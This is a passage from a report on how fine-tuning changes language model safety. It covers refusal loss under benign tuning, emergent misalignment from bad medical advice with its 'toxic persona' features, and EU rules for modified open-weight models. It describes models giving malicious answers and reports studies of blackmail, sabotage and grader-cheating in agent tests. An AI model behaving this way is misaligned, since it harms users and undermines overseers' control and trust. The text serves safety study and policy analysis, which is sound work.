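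Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may lose its safety training, or that the push to be helpful may outweigh it. A model that no longer detects harmful requests can have the same refusal rate as one that detects them and answers anyway. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, investigated this in 138 tuned versions of eight chat models. For each original model, they built probes, which are simple classifiers that use the model's internal activity to estimate whether a request is harmful. They then applied the same probes to the tuned versions.

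At the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. The change appeared just before the model began its reply, when the activity for harmful requests had moved closer to the activity for harmless ones. This shift was largest in the versions that refused least. *DataShield* (2026) also concludes that harmless tuning leaves a model's perception of harm intact and makes it more compliant in general.

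*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting and adapts the standard remedies for it. Forgetting describes the change in behaviour, but the probes suggest that the model retains the information it would need to refuse. The refusals may therefore be recoverable, and a monitor that reads this information from inside the model could keep working after tuning. However, a probe can show that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

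### The kind of data matters

Cao and colleagues tuned models on three sets of general instructions and two sets of exam-style questions, all harmless. They counted refusals as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Under the lighter of their two training methods, tuning on Alpaca, one of the general instruction sets, weakened refusals in all 21 tuned versions of the seven main models, with a median rise of 22 points. Tuning on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, weakened refusals in none, and tuning on the other exam-style set, of school mathematics problems, did so in only one model.

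By contrast, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary tuning on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, substantially reduced refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models that Cao and colleagues had tested. The two studies used different harmful requests and may have trained the model differently. A developer therefore can't assume from a dataset's name that a model tuned on it will still refuse harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* proposes a training method that protects the parts of a model's internal activity associated with refusal. This method preserved more refusals than ordinary tuning, but the model performed slightly worse on the new task.

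These results may not hold for the largest commercial models, because Cao and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and did not study tuning by reinforcement learning.

### Medical models against general ones

In *MedSafetyBench*, Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested whether existing medical models refuse unethical requests. They wrote 1,800 requests that violate the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics, such as one for help hiding a doctor's error, and used half for testing. Another model scored each response from 1, for a full refusal, to 5, for full compliance. The medical models averaged between 1.36 and 2.98 on the medical requests, depending on the model and how the requests were written, and complied more readily than safety-trained general models.

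To Han and colleagues' knowledge, the medical models came from versions of Llama that had never had safety training, so they had few refusals to lose, and the results don't show that medical tuning removed them. The study is better evidence that further tuning can add refusals. Han and colleagues tuned three of the medical models on examples of refusals, and all three became less willing to comply with harmful requests. Medical examples also improved their responses to harmful requests outside medicine, and general examples improved their responses to harmful medical requests. Scores on four tests of medical knowledge held up, though such tests don't measure whether a model has begun to refuse legitimate questions from doctors.

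More recent studies include medical versions of models that had safety training. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 high-risk medical requests about subjects such as poisoning and overdoses. They counted an answer as unsafe if it contained any unsafe medical content, and as actionable if it gave concrete instructions that could cause harm.

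| Model | Unsafe answers | Actionable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general) | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |

All three medical models did worse than the general one, but by very different amounts. Judging by its name, the second model started from the Instruct version, which has safety training. The other two rows measure the effect of tuning only if those models did too. If UltraMedical started from the plain pre-trained Llama, then, like the models in MedSafetyBench, it had no trained refusals to lose.

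A model that refuses to write dangerous advice might still carry out a dangerous order, so developers should test for both. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) put models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. They compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts and found that medical tuning had no significant safety benefit overall, though individual models could still have become more or less safe.

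Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote each harmful instruction as a similar harmless one to measure false refusals. A developer comparing a model before and after tuning needs the same check, because a model tuned on too many refusals could look safer but refuse so many harmless requests that it becomes useless.

### Safer training data and outside filters

Medical data can teach a model unsafe behaviour even if nobody intends it to. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, examined doctors' answers to about 100,000 patient questions on a consultation website. A language model rated only 27.68% of the answers as relatively safe for patients. The rating criteria included harmful advice and overconfident diagnoses, which a model trained on these answers could learn to imitate.

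Shi and colleagues then tuned models on different mixtures of unscreened answers and safer ones. Doctors had reviewed many of the safer answers, and an algorithm had selected the rest. As the share of safer answers rose from zero to 100%, a Llama model's share of safe responses rose from 38% to 75%. Its medical quality score also rose at first, peaking at 21.3% with an even mixture, then fell to 19.8% with only the safer answers. Because the comparison is between tuned versions, it shows that the choice of data matters but not how much safety the original model lost.

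A separate filter still works after a model is tuned, but it makes mistakes. In Li and colleagues' tests, the filter Llama-Guard-3-1B caught 98.6% of the harmful requests but also blocked 7.4% of ordinary clinical questions. OpenAI's moderation tool blocked only 0.2% of the ordinary questions but missed more than half of the harmful requests.

### What "comparable" requires

A small test can't establish that a tuned model's behaviour is "comparable" to the original's, though developers often describe it that way. If a base model refuses 98 of 100 harmful prompts and its tuned version refuses 92, the refusal rate has fallen by six percentage points and the number of harmful prompts answered has risen from two to eight.

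A different set of 100 prompts would give a somewhat different result. The usual formula for the standard error of the difference gives:

√(0.98 × 0.02 / 100 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 100) = 0.0305, or 3.05 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so here it runs from 0.02 to 11.98 points. But this formula is unreliable when one of the counts is as small as two. Newcombe's method, which works better for rates close to 100%, gives an interval from −0.3 to 13.1 points, so the true change could be anything from none to a fall of 13 points.

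The table uses Newcombe's method for this case and three others.

| Prompts | Base model refuses | Tuned model refuses | 95% interval for the fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 92 | −0.3 to 13.1 |
| 1,000 | 980 | 920 | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| 100 | 98 | 98 | −5.2 to 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 980 | 980 | −1.3 to 1.3 |

The same refusal rates are clear evidence of a loss when measured on 1,000 prompts, but a developer who tested 100 might report "no significant difference" only because the test was too small to settle the question.

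To claim comparable behaviour, the developer should decide before testing how large a fall in the refusal rate would be acceptable, then show that the whole interval lies below that limit. Suppose the limit is two points. A test with 100 prompts is too small even if both models refuse 98, because the interval extends to 5.2 points. If both refuse 980 of 1,000, it extends only to 1.3 points, and the claim is justified. Two points may still be too generous for the most dangerous subjects, since a fall from 98% to 96% doubles the number of harmful prompts answered. A stricter limit would require more prompts.

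Li and colleagues tested 1,100 requests, enough to detect a fairly small change. Unsafe answers rose from 1.6% to 4.8%, an increase of 3.2 percentage points (95% interval roughly 1.7 to 4.7), so the choice of requests is very unlikely to explain the rise.

If both models get the same prompts, publishing the result for each prompt is more informative than publishing only totals. Suppose the tuned model answers the two harmful prompts that the base model answered, plus six more. All six changes are for the worse, which would happen less than 2% of the time if changes in either direction were equally likely. If the tuned model instead refuses those two and answers eight others, the totals are the same but the evidence of a real decline is weaker.

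None of these intervals accounts for randomness in training. Cao and colleagues tuned each model on each dataset three times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. Compliance with harmful requests differed between the three versions by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A developer therefore has to test the exact version it plans to release, and test again after any retuning, even with the same data.

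## Bad medical advice and emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad examples from one field begins to give malicious answers to ordinary questions about other subjects. Harmless tuning can cause a different problem, in which the model complies with harmful requests that it used to refuse. Training on bad medical advice is one known cause of emergent misalignment, so a developer who tunes a model on medicine or biology needs to know whether correct material could have the same effect.

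### From insecure code to medicine

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that on prompts unrelated to programming, the tuned model suggested violence as a quick way to make money and argued for eradicating humanity.

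*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that emergent misalignment did not appear in the controls, which were trained on secure code or on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Students of computer security need examples of flawed code, so supplying them is honest help. The flaws were the same with or without the educational request, so they can't have caused the misalignment by themselves.

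In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) then looked for the simplest conditions that would produce the effect. Their training data included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which reuses these datasets, reports that training on them can lead a model to recommend self-harm or express a desire to take over the world when asked unrelated questions.

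*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Turner and colleagues experimented with models as small as half a billion parameters, and that a model with 14 billion could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. The paper doesn't specify which dataset produced these figures. Coherence matters because tuning can damage a model so badly that it produces nonsense, and a judge might mistake some of it for misalignment.

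Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 health questions and three answers to each: one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail. The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, and did the same for seven other subjects, including law, car maintenance and science.

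They tested the copies with 44 questions, such as how to make money quickly or what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o also graded the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Every set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, and no set of correct advice did. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

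Ten of the test's 44 questions are about health, so a model that had only learned to give bad health advice could get a misalignment score of up to 23% without misbehaving elsewhere. But the copies trained on bad car advice became about as misaligned as those trained on bad health advice, and one of the car-advice copies suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money.

### A character that would give such advice

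Wang and colleagues trace emergent misalignment to what a model learns during pre-training. Pre-training text includes the words of careful doctors, liars, villains and comedians, and a model has to represent how each of them talks to predict what comes next. Tuning on bad medical advice favours any change that makes such advice more likely. Strengthening the representation of a malicious or sarcastic character does this for thousands of questions at once. That character would also give bad answers about money and politics, so those become more likely too.

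To test this idea, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable kind of text. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after tuning on wrong advice. They then strengthened or weakened individual features, a technique called steering, and observed how the model's answers changed.

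The most powerful feature normally responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the tuned copies suppressed them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the feature affects misalignment, because the researchers changed the feature directly. Several of the other powerful features concerned sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

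OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to reward its o3-mini model for wrong answers. The model became misaligned in several of the subjects tested, even though it received only scores and had no bad examples to copy. Its chain of thought sometimes described the model as a character other than ChatGPT, such as a "bad boy".

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later found similar features in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering a single feature raised an ordinary model's misalignment rate to as much as 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

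If the character comes from pre-training, researchers should be able to find it before any harmful tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding it at that stage, with random patterns as a control. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before tuning, and could predict from it how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

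### Undoing the effect with good data

A small amount of good data can apparently reverse much of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which represented a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, lowering the score to 0.5%, even though the misalignment came from training on code.

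The reversal was less complete than those scores suggest. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Good data from another field seems to have stopped the bad behaviour from spreading without fully removing the original tendency to write insecure code.

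*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why, in its experiments too, a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers corrected for length, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. A developer who finds a quick cure should therefore check that the good examples don't differ superficially from the bad ones.

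Mixing ordinary data into the training set may also prevent emergent misalignment. *Activation Oracles* tuned two models, with eight and nine billion parameters, on each of three kinds of bad advice, and filled half of every dataset with ordinary conversations. Neither model became noticeably misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Of the six tuned models, only a Qwen model trained on bad financial advice did, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time (±8 points).

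Wang and colleagues found that diluting wrong health advice with correct health advice protected less than adding general conversation. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when only a quarter of the answers were wrong. The studies used different models, so the difference may not come from the added data. But general conversation might also protect better than correct medical answers because it reinforces good behaviour across many subjects.

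### Rival explanations

Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so far. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes narrow tuning as eroding a model's existing safety training. If so, tuning should have little effect on a model without safety training. But Wang and colleagues found that training on wrong advice made a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had no safety training, about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so erosion can't be the whole explanation. It may still contribute, because in the reinforcement learning experiments the helpful-only model became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one.

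Another explanation is that broad misalignment depends on the intent the examples imply. Betley's educational control supports this, since the same code had no broad effect when the user had a legitimate reason to want it. This explanation is compatible with the persona account, because the implied intent could determine which character the tuning strengthens.

Being bad at everything may also be easier to learn than being bad at one thing. A model that gives harmful health advice but stays honest elsewhere has to learn both a new behaviour and where to apply it. Zhang and colleagues varied the course of training to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned in general, and found no strong example. This gives the idea some support, though another training method might produce such a model.

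*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that tuning damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct and stable, instead of just moving it towards a harmful one. To distinguish between these explanations, the paper proposes applying the harmful tuning while training the model to preserve how it answers as other characters. If the assistant still becomes malicious, a collapse isn't necessary for emergent misalignment.

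Whether it is safe to tune a model on correct answers to honest biology questions depends on which of these explanations is right. It should be safe if the effect depends on implied malice or a harmful character, but it could be harmful if tuning erodes safety training regardless of content.

### Wrong answers compared with correct ones

In the broadest test of this difference, Domingues and colleagues tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets meant to cause emergent misalignment, including wrong medical and scientific material. For 12 of the datasets, they also tuned each model on correct or well-behaved answers to the same questions.

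The study's benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. It excludes questions on the subject of the training data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice is expected to give it. The study also measured general ability, to avoid mistaking a less capable model for a malicious one.

They report each change as a share of the room for things to get worse:

shift = (rate after tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

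If a model's rate of misbehaviour rises from 20% to 60%, for example, the shift is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A shift of 0 means no change, and a negative shift means the model improved. The table gives the average shifts for the four behaviours that the researchers score against a reference answer.

| Behaviour | After bad training answers | After good answers to the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stating falsehoods (hallucination) | 0.254 | 0.029 |
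| Telling users what they want to hear | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |

Tuning on the control set of good medical answers caused almost no harm and even reduced deception. This is hard to explain if tuning erodes good conduct regardless of content. It is also the most reassuring result here for developers of biology models, because the good answers resemble the material they intend to use.

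The bad answers affected some models much more than others. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, the shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, so it did not track model size. The tuning method was applied to only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, which may explain why that model hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the other differences could be due to chance.

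Answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons changed least, with no model's average shift above 0.176. That is mildly encouraging, but the automated judges agreed with a human annotator less on these answers than on any other kind.

Many studies test for emergent misalignment with eight questions from Betley and colleagues' original work, but this short test can miss real changes. The open-weight models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, yet EMERGE detected a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Across the whole study, scores on the short test tracked the overall amount of misbehaviour well but deception much less well.

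### When good behaviour spreads

Narrow training can also improve a model's behavior in situations the training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Anthropic using fictional dilemmas in which a model acting as an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average.

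| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about ethics | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

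The advice was the least like the test, because the model only had to help a person think through a problem. Training on it still matched the best test result with about 1/28 as much text, and produced the best overall score on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour. Training on imitations of the test improved the test score but did not improve the audit score by a similar amount, so a developer who looked only at the test might have thought the problem was solved.

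The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

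This looks like the reverse of emergent misalignment, since examples that imply a good character seem to encourage good behaviour elsewhere. Han and colleagues taught medical models to refuse harmful medical requests, and the models also became more cautious outside medicine, which fits the same pattern.

But good behaviour doesn't spread reliably. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on behalf of an Anthropic research team in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In Kutasov's experiments, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. A company that tunes and renames a model would be wise to test it under the new name.

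Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report more encouraging results for specific failures. They had AI agents develop training to correct ten failures, such as deception, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results don't contradict Lindsey, because training that corrects deception on several tests may still leave the rest of a model's character unchanged.

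The same training can also have different effects depending on what a model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both identical alignment training, and the models adopted different values. A biology dataset that is harmless for one base model therefore needs testing again on another.

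### From bad medical advice to correct biology

The experiments on emergent misalignment used examples that were deliberately wrong or harmful, while a developer's biology data is meant to be correct. The controls suggest that correct data is safe, at least in the amounts tested. However, the experiments used datasets of thousands of examples, while TxGemma was trained on millions.

Real biology data will contain mistakes, such as mislabeled samples and published findings that fail to replicate. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when a quarter of the health answers were wrong. When 5% were wrong, the misalignment score was still zero, but the toxic persona feature inside the model was already more active.

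The 5% and 25% figures do not establish a safe limit for ordinary errors. The wrong answers in the experiment came from one model instructed to be wrong, so they may have shared a tone that pointed to a particular character. Honest errors vary more and imply no common motive. If the persona account is correct, training on a thousand mislabelled cell samples should cause less misalignment than training on a thousand answers that confidently discourage patients from seeing their doctors.

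Medical conversations call for more caution than laboratory measurements because they can contain a lot of unsafe advice, as did the consultation data that Shi and colleagues examined. Screening helps, but *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Reinforcement learning can introduce a different kind of error if the model learns to exploit its grader. For example, a developer might reward a model for protein designs that score well in a computer program, and the model might learn to produce designs that get high scores but would fail in a laboratory. OpenAI's researchers found that a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

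Training a model to refuse less is a separate concern from training it on wrong advice. The helpful-only GPT-4o scored 7% on the misalignment test before any such training. Its bad answers were confined to a few areas, and the model was not malicious in general, but they included suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Nobody had intended this behaviour, and tuning on harmless human-written data made it more common.

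Relaxing the biology refusals in GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was a much smaller change, and its effect may depend on what the training examples imply about the model's character. Answering a scientist with a legitimate project resembles writing the educational code, which did no broad damage, while answering someone who appears to want a weapon would imply a very different character. OpenAI's examples probably involve legitimate projects, since it kept the refusals of malicious requests.

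OpenAI has not published a test for emergent misalignment in GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The controls in EMERGE come closest to a measurement, but they involve much smaller datasets and no deliberate relaxation of refusals. Domingues and colleagues have released their code, so anyone could compare TxGemma-Chat with Gemma 2. OpenAI could compare GPT-Rosalind with GPT-5.5 in the same way and also check whether the toxic persona feature, or its equivalent in the newer model, has become more active.

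If a tuned model gives a malicious answer once in a thousand responses, asking it each of OpenAI's 44 questions once would miss the problem 96% of the time (0.999⁴⁴), compared with 4% for EMERGE's 3,202 questions.

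## When someone else tunes the model: open weights and the law

OpenAI never gives customers a copy of GPT-Rosalind, so it can test every version before release and withdraw one that turns out to be unsafe. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control. Anyone can download the model and tune it for biology, and the developer may never find out. The tuned model still needs to be tested, but current European and Californian rules often don't require anyone to do it.

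### Why vetting stops at the download

Trusted access works only while people need an account with the developer, and a person who has downloaded a model doesn't need one. The model runs on their own computer, where the developer can't see the questions, block an answer or add a safeguard. If the developer finds that the model's refusals are weak, it can release a corrected version, but the old copies will keep working.

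A developer could check people's identities before letting them download the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, allow such checks for models with a free and open-source licence, as long as the checks don't unfairly discriminate. They also allow licence terms that forbid uses with a significant risk to public safety. But the licence must let people redistribute the model, so a university that passed the check could give a copy to someone who would have failed it. Licence terms would also probably not stop someone planning an attack, because they deter only people who fear a lawsuit, as most companies do.

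Many people who tune open-weight models have honest aims, like the researchers who trained small models on German medical text. They can still weaken a model's refusals by accident, and a small team may lack both the test questions and the expertise to notice.

### The assessment of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025 as it prepared to release gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Developers of earlier open-weight models had tested how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that such tests give little information about what the model could do after someone tunes it. They therefore tried to estimate the worst a skilled, malicious person could do by tuning gpt-oss for biology or hacking.

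OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss with the company's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They concluded that even in the worst case gpt-oss would be less capable than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold. They also concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase what open-weight models could do in biology, but would not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss had not reached High. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

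OpenAI relied more on the comparison with existing models than it had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little after releasing the weights. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model protects few people if anyone can already download an equally capable one. The weakness is that every release changes what the next one is compared with. If ten developers in turn each release a model that scores two points higher than the last, the best open-weight score rises by 20 points, though each step was small. OpenAI's High threshold doesn't have this weakness because it compares a model with the tools of 2021.

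The reassuring conclusion also dates from 2025. By the time of the assessment, OpenAI was already treating its closed model ChatGPT Agent as High. If open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, as SecureBio estimates, the best open-weight models of late 2026 are probably well ahead of ChatGPT Agent. A developer who releases one today needs a new assessment.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that the protection gained by leaving hazardous data out of a model's original training may not hold after further training.

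### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers must also document the model, though the Act exempts many open-source developers from this.

The Act has stricter rules for the most advanced models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, even if the weights are free to download. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations. This total is called the model's training compute.

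The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

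A modifier who becomes a provider normally has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties, including evaluation.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A company whose modification falls below the one-third threshold therefore has good reason to expect no new duties. Because the threshold is only indicative, though, the Commission could still decide that the modification had changed the model's systemic risk enough to make the company a provider.

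Different rules apply when a developer tunes its own model. The Commission treats all of the developer's later training as part of the same model's life, and the provider of a model with systemic risk must assess that risk throughout the model's life. GPT-5.5 is almost certainly a model with systemic risk. Under the Commission's approach, OpenAI's duty in Europe to assess risk would therefore cover GPT-Rosalind-5.5, however little compute the tuning took. If another company had done the same tuning on a copy of GPT-5.5 supplied by OpenAI, that company would probably have had no duty to evaluate the result.

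Some developers let customers tune a model through an API without giving them the weights. The Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification, so in these cases the duty could stay with the developer.

### A tuning run far below the line

Suppose a start-up downloads a model whose training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations and tunes it on biology with 3 × 10²³ operations. The calculation is:

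- the line is one-third of 3 × 10²⁵, or 10²⁵ operations;
- the tuning run is 3 × 10²³ / 10²⁵ = 0.03, or 3% of the line.

The start-up could do 33 such runs without crossing the line. If it doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead set the line for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The run would still use only 9% of that.

The rule can also be expressed roughly in terms of data. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training examples, and tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged. To meet the test, a modifier who continues the original kind of training would therefore need about a third as much data as the original developer used. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that is about 3.3 trillion, roughly 350 times as much as the German medical text in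 Doll and colleagues' experiments. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its test, which it describes as "primarily forward-looking".

Even so, the tuned model may have an evaluator. The original model in this example took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so its provider must assess its systemic risks. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change those risks. This seems to imply that the provider should try to foresee the effects of smaller ones, which it could do with an assessment like the one for gpt-oss. Such an assessment can estimate how dangerous skilled people could make a model, but it can't establish whether a particular start-up's version still refuses the right requests.

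A larger gap exists for models trained with just under 10²⁵ operations. Suppose the original training took 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁵, is high enough for a presumption of systemic risk. But the modification used only 22% of the original compute, so the one-third test doesn't make the company a provider, and the original developer stayed below the 10²⁵ threshold. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe an earlier proposal from the EU's AI Office that would also have made a modifier a provider when the combined compute first crossed 10²⁵. The Commission did not include that rule in the final section on modifiers. It can designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative, but it would first have to know that the tuned model exists.

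### Why regulators chose compute

The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It chose compute because a single number reflects both model size and the amount of training data, and because developers can estimate it fairly easily. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said of the guidelines' compute threshold for general-purpose models that companies should find it fairly easy to check whether the rules cover them.

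A company can also estimate compute before it starts training, while a test of dangerous abilities needs a finished model and people who know what to look for, such as virologists. Most companies that tune a model for customer service or contract review don't employ such people. If every modification made a company a provider, many of these companies would have to complete paperwork that didn't improve biosecurity.

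The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute because training a larger model on the same dataset takes more compute. Under a single fixed threshold, a company that tuned a large model could become a provider while another that tuned a small model on the same data would not.

### Why compute is a poor guide to biological risk

Compute measures how much training a company did, but the risk depends largely on the content of that training. A tuning run of 3 × 10²³ operations on hotel bookings counts the same as a run of that size on virology experiments. The rule can also be too strict. A company that used half the original compute to teach a model to write poetry would become a provider without adding any biological risk.

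Small tuning runs can have large effects. Hacker and Holweg give the example of emergent misalignment, which OpenAI's researchers produced in GPT-4o by tuning it on only 6,000 bad answers about health. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) note that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. Weakening a model's refusals is therefore easier than teaching it biology, and could take very little compute.

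The allowance also grows with the compute used to train the original model, so the most capable models, which probably need the closest attention, have the largest allowance. A company could tune a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations using almost 10²⁶ more without reaching the threshold. That is over three times the compute used for the original training of the model in the start-up example.

The one-third test also does not cover a company connecting a model to a database of sensitive documents or to protein design software, because neither change involves training.

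### Measuring the change directly

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing how the original and modified models behave. One method scores both models on several broad abilities and adds up the differences, so changes of 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.1 would total 0.4. A regulator would treat the modified model as new if the total exceeded a chosen limit. Another method compares the two models' answers to individual questions on a benchmark.

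Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first method for general-purpose models because it captures broad changes and depends less on the choice of benchmark. But they acknowledge that it is unsuitable for detecting a model that has improved at only a few specific tasks. That is the change that matters in biology, so a question-by-question comparison on biology benchmarks would be more useful. Either method could miss a change in refusals. They also suggest measuring a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave, but leave the details to future work.

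The study argues that regulators need experiments to establish how well compute and other simple measures predict changes in behaviour, and outlines how to run them. It doesn't reject compute as a shortcut, but until someone runs these experiments on tuned biology models, nobody knows whether a third is a sensible fraction.

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third line and add "consequence scanning", a structured review of the harm a modification might cause. A company whose review found a major risk would become a provider even if it had used little compute. The start-up in the example would have to consider what its biology data might enable, while a company that tuned a model on well-curated industrial data would usually have no further duties. They considered requiring full tests after every tuning run but thought this would burden companies that lack the capacity to do them.

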